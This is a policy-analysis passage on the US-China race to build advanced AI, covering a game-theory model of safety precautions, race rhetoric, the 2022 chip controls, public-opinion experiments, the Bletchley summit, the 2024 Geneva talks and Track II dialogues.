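Each team in the model has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

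A team rates its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The lead is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. Call the leader's safety level s, the lead Δ and the enmity e. The second team has two options:

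- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team rates that outcome at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own precautions until it just overtakes the leader. Because it starts Δ behind, its safety level must fall to s − Δ. Success is worth 1, so this option is worth s − Δ.

The second team holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead exceeds the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

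With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The second team would have to drop its safety level to 0.3 to win. Winning that way is worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity doubles, the leader must halve its safety level to stay ahead. If the lead also doubles, the leader's safety level returns to 0.5.

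| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

### Widening the lead or reducing enmity

People who want democracies to lead in AI hope to widen the leader's margin over its rivals. That is part of the reasoning behind the entente, Amodei's 2024 name for a coalition of democracies that secures a lead and then bargains from strength. Critics of the framing want to reduce the enmity between competitors, which Armstrong and colleagues suggested doing by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

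Both approaches work in the model, but a single policy can change both the lead and the enmity. Export controls on chips may widen the American lead but also persuade Chinese leaders that an American victory would endanger them. If the lead and the enmity both grow by half, the leader is no safer.

The paper gives every team the same enmity for simplicity, but only the second team's enmity enters the calculation above, because the leader would rather win in any case. If the United States is ahead, the enmity that affects the danger is therefore Beijing's, meaning how bad it thinks an American victory would be. In this model, American talk about democracy would increase the danger if it led Chinese leaders to expect worse treatment after losing, while a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would reduce it.

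In the paper's model, once two teams know their own capabilities, sharing that information lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is moderate but not when it is extreme. Suppose that the teams' capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. With enmity at 1, the figures are 75%, 83% and 83%. These results are a reason for caution about exchanges that reveal how advanced each side's models are, although a warning about an accident need not reveal much about capability.

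The model leaves out most of what diplomats do. The teams cannot sign an agreement or inspect each other's work, and they race only once. Nothing one team does changes the other's enmity. Each team decides as a single unit, whereas a government may want a slower pace than its companies do. The concern that an authoritarian government would use working AI for repression can enter the model only as a reason for high enmity.

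*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The 2013 model fixes the value of a disaster at 0, whereas this one treats it as a loss that can be larger than the gain from winning. Suppose the two states are evenly matched and fairly confident that superintelligence is possible. If the loser of a safe race gets nothing, the paper's formula implies that a mutual pause is stable once each state considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the loser gets 30% of the value of victory, the threshold falls to 0.8. Restraint is therefore easier when states have less to fear from defeat, as in the 2013 model.

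A large lead is less helpful in this model than in the 2013 one. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and the loser gets nothing. The leader will then pause whenever its rival does. But the trailing state will agree only if it considers a catastrophe at least about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. A coalition that secured a large lead before proposing limits might find China less willing to accept them, unless it also offered China a good share of the benefits.

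Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model also assumes a single round and treats each nation as one rational actor. We can't learn from either model whether a speech or slogan changes enmity, because that requires evidence about how people respond to words.

### China's 2017 plan and the language of a race

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for AI development. Its goal for 2030, in one translation, was for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center". Western commentators largely read this as an ambition to dominate, according to Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company, told a summit that year, "By 2030, they will dominate the industries of AI." Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, later replied that China wanted to be a global centre of innovation, not the only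 one.

Chinese has no definite article, so readers cannot tell from the original text whether the plan meant "a" centre or "the" centre. Fu also had a motive to make the plan sound modest. Still, a country can aim to be a leader without expecting everyone else to lose, and Schmidt's version left out that possibility.

American companies soon used the idea of a race to seek government funding and argue against restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition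 would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, when senators were considering stricter privacy rules.

The language may have been less dominant than these examples suggest. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such descriptions grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. Most writers used the idea to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to call for action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. These counts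 include competition between companies and between allies, so they measure the spread of competitive language in general and are weak evidence about language concerning democracy or China.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave the first prominent warning about this language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the risks of a real race from the risks of talking about one. They worried that the talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and they looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. The paper won a joint best paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics.

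Security experts took up the argument. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the perception of a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind, because it would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* called for a different narrative, saying that comparisons with an arms race concealed more than they clarified. These were reasonable predictions, but the experts could not yet point to a safety measure that a company or government had dropped because of talk of a race.

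### Techno-democracies and the 2022 chip controls

Around 2020 American strategists began to describe the contest less as a rivalry between two countries and more as one between two kinds of government. In late 2020 Jared Cohen, then a Google executive, and Richard Fontaine, who headed a Washington think tank, proposed that twelve "techno-democracies" form a group to coordinate technology policy. The proposal also had a practical purpose. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but they depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands and Japan, so a group of democracies could coordinate rules that the United States could not easily enforce alone.

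Schmidt's views became more influential when he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it. The commission warned in its 2021 report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", as Transformer recounts. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. But it also recommended a high-level technology dialogue with China, and advised the US government to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The commissioners evidently thought the US could compete with China and still make specific agreements with it.

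President Biden made the contest between political systems a theme of his foreign policy. At his first press conference as president, in March 2021, he described a battle between democracies and autocracies over which could work in the 21st century. That December he hosted a Summit for Democracy and did not invite China. At the summit, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced an initiative to stop exports of surveillance technology to governments that would use it for repression, which made the buyer's political system directly relevant.

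The most consequential policy came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. To justify the rules, officials mainly cited China's military modernisation, including its weapons of mass destruction, but also human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Previously, the government had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

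It is hard to say how much the democratic framing contributed to the controls. The Cairo Review and Transformer both attribute them partly to the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins, a belief that could apply to any rival. The military argument would also apply to a hostile democracy. Only the human rights argument depends on how China is governed. The framing may have helped win support from allies, but the administration had enough other reasons to impose the controls.

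Personal networks also played a part. Transformer, citing WIRED's reporting, traces the preparation of the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on the Schmidt commission and had earlier researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues produced their race model. So some of the people most concerned about AI disasters helped design a policy that widened the lead and that critics later blamed for increasing enmity.

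### Testing the messages on the public

The best-known experiment on AI race messages predates the chip controls. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran it in June 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults, and they registered their analysis plan in advance. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then also based at Oxford, published the survey. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 to match the American population by age, gender, race and education (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix A*).

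All the respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Three other groups of about 500 each read an additional message:

- The nationalist message called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official.
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might deploy military systems they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
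- The common-humanity message gave the same warning, followed by Stephen Hawking's view that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI even if this worsened the arms race. The other favoured working hard to cooperate with China, for example on joint research or common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. The weighted results in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* give these shares:

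| Message | Agree with military investment | Disagree with military investment | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect. It lowered average agreement with military investment by 27%, which is only about 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to +2. None of the messages clearly affected support for cooperation.

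Even the one positive result is weak evidence. The war-risk and common-humanity messages used the same warning paragraph and differed only in the quotation, yet the common-humanity message had no effect on military investment. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning. But with three messages and two questions, one significant result could also be due to chance.

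The experiment found no effect on support for cooperation, which is some evidence against the idea that a few hostile sentences turn the public against it. However, with groups of 500, the experiment could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points. Everyone, including the control group, had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of race framing as a whole. None of the messages contrasted democracy with authoritarian rule.

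Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05 overall and −0.12 among people who had read the war-risk message, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. On average, Americans put the chance that the two countries could cooperate at 48% for making AI safe and aligned with human values, and at 40% for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. This modest difference suggests that people can see China's political system as more of an obstacle on some issues than on others.

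Later surveys show that the public wants both leadership and safety, and that the balance between them depends on the question asked. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader that highly. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, so RAND concluded that concern about China came from broader rivalry rather than fears about AI specifically. By June 2026, 22% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) considered American leadership in AI not too or not at all important.

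Neither of those questions involved a trade-off. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. But supporting stricter rules at home doesn't necessarily mean wanting an agreement with Beijing. In the 2026 study *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation, while respondents in the United States and China did not.

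These polls did not randomly assign people to read different descriptions of China, so they cannot show how the framing affects opinion. A direct test would present the same proposed agreement to everyone, describing China as an authoritarian rival to half of them and simply as another country to the rest. It would also need Chinese respondents, since in the race model the attitude of the side that is behind matters most. Even then, the officials who negotiate agreements may respond to the same words differently from the public.

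### Research ties and cross-cultural cooperation

Scientists are more directly involved in cooperation than the public, and from 2018 the American government investigated some of their ties to China. That November the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics over undisclosed Chinese links. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. Gabbott writes that in a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, more than 42% of those of Chinese descent based in the United States reported feeling racially profiled by the US government.

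AI researchers in the two countries nonetheless continued to publish together. Stanford University's 2022 AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field, found that they co-authored far more papers than researchers from any other pair of countries. Gabbott writes that these collaborations decreased as tensions rose, but the next edition of the index found that they grew by 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the smallest annual rise since 2010.

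We cannot attribute the slowdown to the initiative alone, because the pandemic also stopped most travel between the two countries, and Chinese researchers had more potential partners at home than before. The initiative targeted theft and concealed funding, and democratic framing was not its main feature. Scientists afraid of prosecution would have been just as afraid if officials had never mentioned democracy.

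In a 2020 paper, researchers from Cambridge and Beijing argued that different political and philosophical traditions need not prevent cooperation on AI ethics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, wrote it with Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu. They argued that mistrust between cultures comes more from misunderstandings and less from fundamental disagreements than people often suppose. Chinese scholars commonly read English, but few Western scholars read Chinese, so Western debate depends heavily on translations like the one of the 2017 plan. The researchers recommended translating more key documents, alternating major conferences between continents, and creating joint programmes for young researchers.

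They also argued that people can agree on a specific rule while justifying it differently. Gabbott gives the example of fairness. A Chinese industry alliance and a draft White House bill of rights both called for AI that does not worsen the position of disadvantaged groups, and neither side had to accept the other's philosophy to do so. This is encouraging for safety cooperation, since two governments could agree to test models for help with biological weapons without first agreeing about elections.

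But shared wording can hide very different conduct. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 called for respect for privacy, dignity, freedom and rights while the Chinese state was using AI to monitor minorities. Better translation would not remove the disagreement over such conduct, and in some cases would make it clearer.

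## First government contacts with China on AI safety, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the British government had to decide whether to seek shared wording with China on the dangers of advanced AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, planned for that November at Bletchley Park. Members of his own party objected, using arguments close to the democratic-versus-authoritarian framing.

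### The dispute over the invitation

In September, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed that Britain had invited China to its AI summit. A week earlier, news had broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*.

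Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. In a letter quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she wrote that Beijing had a "fundamentally different attitude to the West about AI" and saw it as a means of state control. She added that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, as Forrest and Devlin reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (2023). Her first objection depends on China's political system, but the second would apply to any unreliable government and matters less if countries are asked to promise little at a summit.

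Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher policy on China, shared much of this view. He expected open and closed societies to compete for influence over countries such as India, and he feared that rulers would use AI to make opposition impossible. Yet he called the invitation "broadly good news" because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had started. Seely believed in this contest between political systems as firmly as Truss did, so that belief alone cannot explain why she opposed the invitation.

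Jonathan Berry, the minister responsible for AI, defended inviting China to the summit by separating safety from technology sharing. He told City A.M. (*UK minister*) that Britain would share innovations only with allies, but that the summit was about "the safety of our species". This separation works well for general discussion of risks but less well for dual-use technical research.

Before the summit, researchers at a workshop had debated whether it should include China, as Garfinkel and Heim describe in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* Several participants thought the summit might be the only good chance to include China, because the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, would leave it out by default. China was still forming its AI policy and would be more likely to accept rules it had helped to write. But its presence could also put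 off other countries, increase disagreement and prevent discussion of sensitive subjects. Garfinkel and Heim noted that smaller side meetings would partly solve these problems, and the British government did much the same by planning a second day for a smaller group.

### What China signed at Bletchley

On the first day of the summit, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because developers fail to make a model do what they intend. They were especially worried about the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

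The signatories promised to do four main things:

- identify the AI safety risks they have in common and build a shared scientific understanding of them;
- develop their own policies for these risks, which may differ according to national circumstances and laws;
- support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on the safety of the most advanced AI;
- keep talking, including at future summits.

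None of this requires a government to test a model, disclose a result or restrict a company, so China and the United States could both comply without changing anything they did. On the ladder of cooperation, the Bletchley Declaration is a joint statement with a promise of shared research. Its main value was that Chinese officials acknowledged on their government's behalf that AI might escape human control, an idea they could previously have dismissed as a Western worry. The participating countries also agreed to nominate experts for a scientific report on AI risks, to be chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

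In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some critics had opposed inviting China and others had said he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. But China was not part of the more demanding agreement reached on the second day, under which ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies would collaborate on testing new models before and after release. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they also planned to work towards shared standards and to pass test results to other countries where they could do so safely.

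It is unclear whether China was excluded from the testing agreement or declined to join it. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions for "like-minded countries". Afterwards, China's science ministry said its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the second day's meeting, although he did not appear in the group photograph. The ministry would not say why China had not backed the agreement, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

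The "like-minded" countries were mainly American allies and partners, not strictly democracies. Singapore, where one party has governed since before independence, joined the testing agreement. For work on national security, governments would naturally prefer even an undemocratic partner to a rival, with or without the democratic framing.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Two weeks before Bletchley, Xi Jinping announced China's proposal for governing AI at a forum in Beijing for countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The proposal, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), contains Beijing's clearest early objection to a coalition of democracies. China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive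 measures", and wanted all countries to have equal rights to AI, whatever their "social system".

The announcement came one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reads the phrase about coercive measures as an apparent reference to them. Xi's officials are very unlikely to have written the whole proposal in a day, but they had a year's experience of the original controls and had watched Washington organise technology groups of democracies since 2021. The objection to ideological lines is therefore partly a response to the framing. But China complained about lines and groups that obstruct other countries' development, so its objection to the framing was tied to its objection to the restrictions. Beijing still listed democracy and freedom among humanity's "common values", though it could do so only because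 it defines both very differently from Washington.

Much of the rest of the proposal has little to do with American rhetoric. China called for more influence and technical assistance for developing countries, and for a new institution within the United Nations to govern AI. According to UN records, China sent the proposal to the UN, which circulated it as an official document. Within weeks, Gao Lin, an official at China's internet regulator, suggested using it as a guide for technical standards and promoting it on "various platforms and occasions", according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The proposal was a bid for influence, which China would have had reason to make even without American rhetoric about autocracies.

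The framing made China's bid easier. Most governments belong to neither the G7 nor any group of "techno-democracies", so a complaint about exclusive clubs appeals to them whatever they think of Beijing. China also adopted some Western ideas about safety, including risk-based testing and keeping AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* suggests that this left room for substantial collaboration, even though China was also using the proposal to protect its sovereignty and its access to AI.

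At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui repeated part of the message, saying that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, took this as an allusion to the chip controls. He said in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China and that cooperation was unlikely. Robert Trager of Oxford University replied that the superpowers had agreed on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without good relations, and neither man blamed the tensions on talk of democracy.

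### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after the Bletchley summit and agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Unofficial dialogues had helped prepare for this agreement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI.

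Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the chip controls. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side.

American officials wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of the most advanced systems. They told reporters beforehand not to expect agreements, and compared the talks to Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). They also planned to complain about China's use of AI for military and security purposes. They would not negotiate over American policies, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024).

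China had broader aims. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese security policy, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing hoped to learn from such discussions, gain influence and present itself as a responsible power. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Beijing also wanted relief from export controls.

The two governments published separate summaries of the talks and issued no joint statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) said the Americans had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese summary, translated by Geopolitechs, called for the UN to lead AI governance and recorded a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". Both sides called the discussion constructive, but they announced no decisions.

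Analysts have mainly given two reasons for this. One is the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, which Brookings says caused the discussion to drift into politics and trade. This explanation is plausible but slightly too simple. Beijing did not send only diplomats. The White House listed China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants, although the list does not show whether their representatives understood AI models. On the American side, Chhabra and Center were also policy officials.

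The other reason is export controls. Singer thinks the two sides came expecting different conversations, one about extreme risks and one about chips. He says the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024 and should do so again. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports this refusal, arguing that a government that treats safety as a concession will not do it well. That may be right, but the refusal left China with little to gain in Geneva except information and prestige.

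Drexel had suggested in 2023 that if the controls convinced Chinese leaders they could not keep up, they might instead push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. There was no sign of this in Geneva. China protested against the controls, and neither government's summary mentions a Chinese proposal to limit advanced models.

The participants said less about causes than the analysts did. China complained in its summary about restrictions. Neither side mentioned the delegates or the difference between democracy and one-party rule. The American complaint about "misuse" came closest to ideology. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) pointed out that the Americans did not explain the term. It could have covered the surveillance of Chinese citizens, but American officials had spoken beforehand mainly about threats to their own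 and their allies' security.

The meeting produced no agreement, but the Americans had not sought one, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for that reason alone. A better test, proposed by Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, was whether the talks would continue. Direct talks about AI safety then froze for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

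### Two UN resolutions

The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. It called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI that would help countries develop, and urged governments not to use systems they could not operate in line with human rights law. More than 120 countries, including China, sponsored it.

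In July the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. China asked for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, a milder version of its complaint about export controls. The United States was among more than 140 sponsors. Both resolutions passed without a vote.

Each government therefore endorsed language that the other could use against it. American diplomats could cite the human rights passage when they criticised Chinese surveillance, and Chinese diplomats could cite the business passage when they criticised the chip controls. The risk was small because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and both of these left out military AI. Competition also made it easier to agree on the texts, since both governments wanted the support of developing countries and neither wanted to be seen opposing help for them.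 One American official told reporters before Geneva that Washington and Beijing were competing to shape the rules on AI but hoped some could be "embraced by all countries", as TechCentral reported.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Schmidt commission had proposed this in 2021. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, and before the Geneva talks American officials were pressing China and Russia to do the same. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with an agreement later that year. If so, the Geneva talks were more useful than they looked at the time.

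According to Brookings, the statement was not a formal agreement, and neither side made its policy depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce a restraint that each wanted anyway. The statement was easy to make because neither leader wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war, and it required no inspections and revealed no secrets. It did not cover the more likely ways for AI to cause a nuclear crisis, such as a faulty warning system or bad advice to a commander who then makes the decision.

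Still, a public promise by both leaders gives military planners on each side a reason to reject proposals that would break it, and gives later negotiators something to build on. Biden's officials had spent years asking for the promise, and China had been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with the United States at all while its arsenal was much smaller than the American one. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones.

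### The network of safety institutes

Four days after the Lima meeting, officials from nine countries and the European Union gathered in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. Members planned to share research, develop good testing practices and make their approaches more consistent. China was not a member, which Brookings considers unfortunate.

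China had signed up to an "internationally inclusive network" of safety research at Bletchley a year earlier, so Beijing could reasonably feel left out. But the signatories had also agreed that smaller groups could contribute to that network, so excluding China did not break the Bletchley Declaration.

The closest thing to an official reason for China's absence from the network is in the testing agreement from Bletchley's second day, whose participants planned to work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". A more practical reason was that China had no official national safety institute in 2024, but this was a weak obstacle, since Australia helped found the network and did not announce its own institute until 2025. RAND also points out that several Chinese institutions were already doing similar work, and that some of their senior staff had publicly supported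 international cooperation.

The security case is stronger. The American and British institutes test some models before release, using access that companies grant voluntarily. A company might well withdraw that access if Chinese officials could learn how its unreleased models behaved or how to get past their safeguards. Testing for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking can also require secret knowledge. RAND's warning that safety methods can improve capabilities applies here too, and it would apply even if China were a democracy with the same armed forces and the same dispute over Taiwan.

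None of this justifies refusing all contact. RAND suggests less technical topics for talks, such as how to run a safety institute and how to define a dangerous level of capability. Sheehan would go further and share some techniques, weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a method made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The effects of real methods are less clear, but weighing them is a better guide to what to share than which countries are involved. The network could have kept China out of joint tests but invited Chinese scientists to discuss general methods.

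### A president who called Xi a dictator

Biden had spoken of a contest between democracies and autocracies since 2021, and he kept doing so while seeking China's cooperation. At a press conference a few hours after the Woodside meeting, a reporter asked whether he still considered Xi a dictator. Biden said he did, because Xi ran a communist country with a form of government totally different from America's. China's Foreign Ministry called the remark extremely wrong. The Geneva talks went ahead six months later, and Xi agreed to the nuclear statement six months after that.

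China's agreements in 2023 and 2024 are good evidence against the claim that Beijing will not make agreements with a government that condemns its political system. They are weaker evidence that such language does no harm, because everything China agreed to required little of it. A government might overlook the condemnation when signing a statement of principle but still be less willing to accept inspections because of it.

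Biden's officials also chose different words when dealing with China directly. After the Geneva talks, the White House described them as part of "responsibly managing competition" and did not mention democracy. Beijing may have found it easier to cooperate because officials used their harshest descriptions when speaking to American voters and allies.

Specific disputes caused more visible trouble. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts at dialogue turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues. In December 2024, about two weeks after the Lima statement, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and Beijing responded by banning exports to the United States of several minerals used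 in chips and weapons. The two governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

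## Unofficial dialogues and joint scientific statements, 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and the end of 2025, the American and Chinese governments held one round of official talks on AI. Scientists and former officials from the two countries met more often, including in England, Beijing and Venice. They agreed on much more, including bans on some kinds of AI system and outside audits of national rules, perhaps because they could not commit their governments to anything.

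Experts from a democracy and a one-party state can evidently describe the dangers of AI in the same words, but it is harder to tell whether anyone in power paid attention.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

One of the oldest Track II dialogues on AI grew out of a conference that Tsinghua University held in July 2019. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the university's security studies centre, recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that, after a session on AI, Brookings approached the centre's chair, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, about regular talks. The first round took place in October 2019.

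Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said that talk of an arms race in Washington and Beijing was one of his reasons. He feared that each country would build up military AI because the other was doing so, and that a misunderstanding could then lead to a conflict neither wanted. He also thought it made sense to start with two countries, because norms about nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and then spread. So race framing, which critics say makes cooperation harder, also gave some people a reason to begin cooperating.

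The participants hold no government office, but some used to. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, was President Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings. The teams meet in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

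Track II meetings commonly follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without revealing who said it. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams also worked quietly, partly to help their governments gain confidence in discussing the same subjects officially. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability". They can adopt an idea or drop it.

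Even confidential dialogues carry risks, because participants from a rival country hear what is said. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that participants could spread knowledge about building dangerous systems or reveal how advanced their own country's systems are.

Much of the teams' work has been on vocabulary. In Munich in February 2024 they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their governments had already published rather than trying to write common ones, which would probably have been vague. A glossary followed that August. A year after the first Munich session, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, said in a panel discussion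 that the aim was "understanding why we define things differently", China Daily reported.

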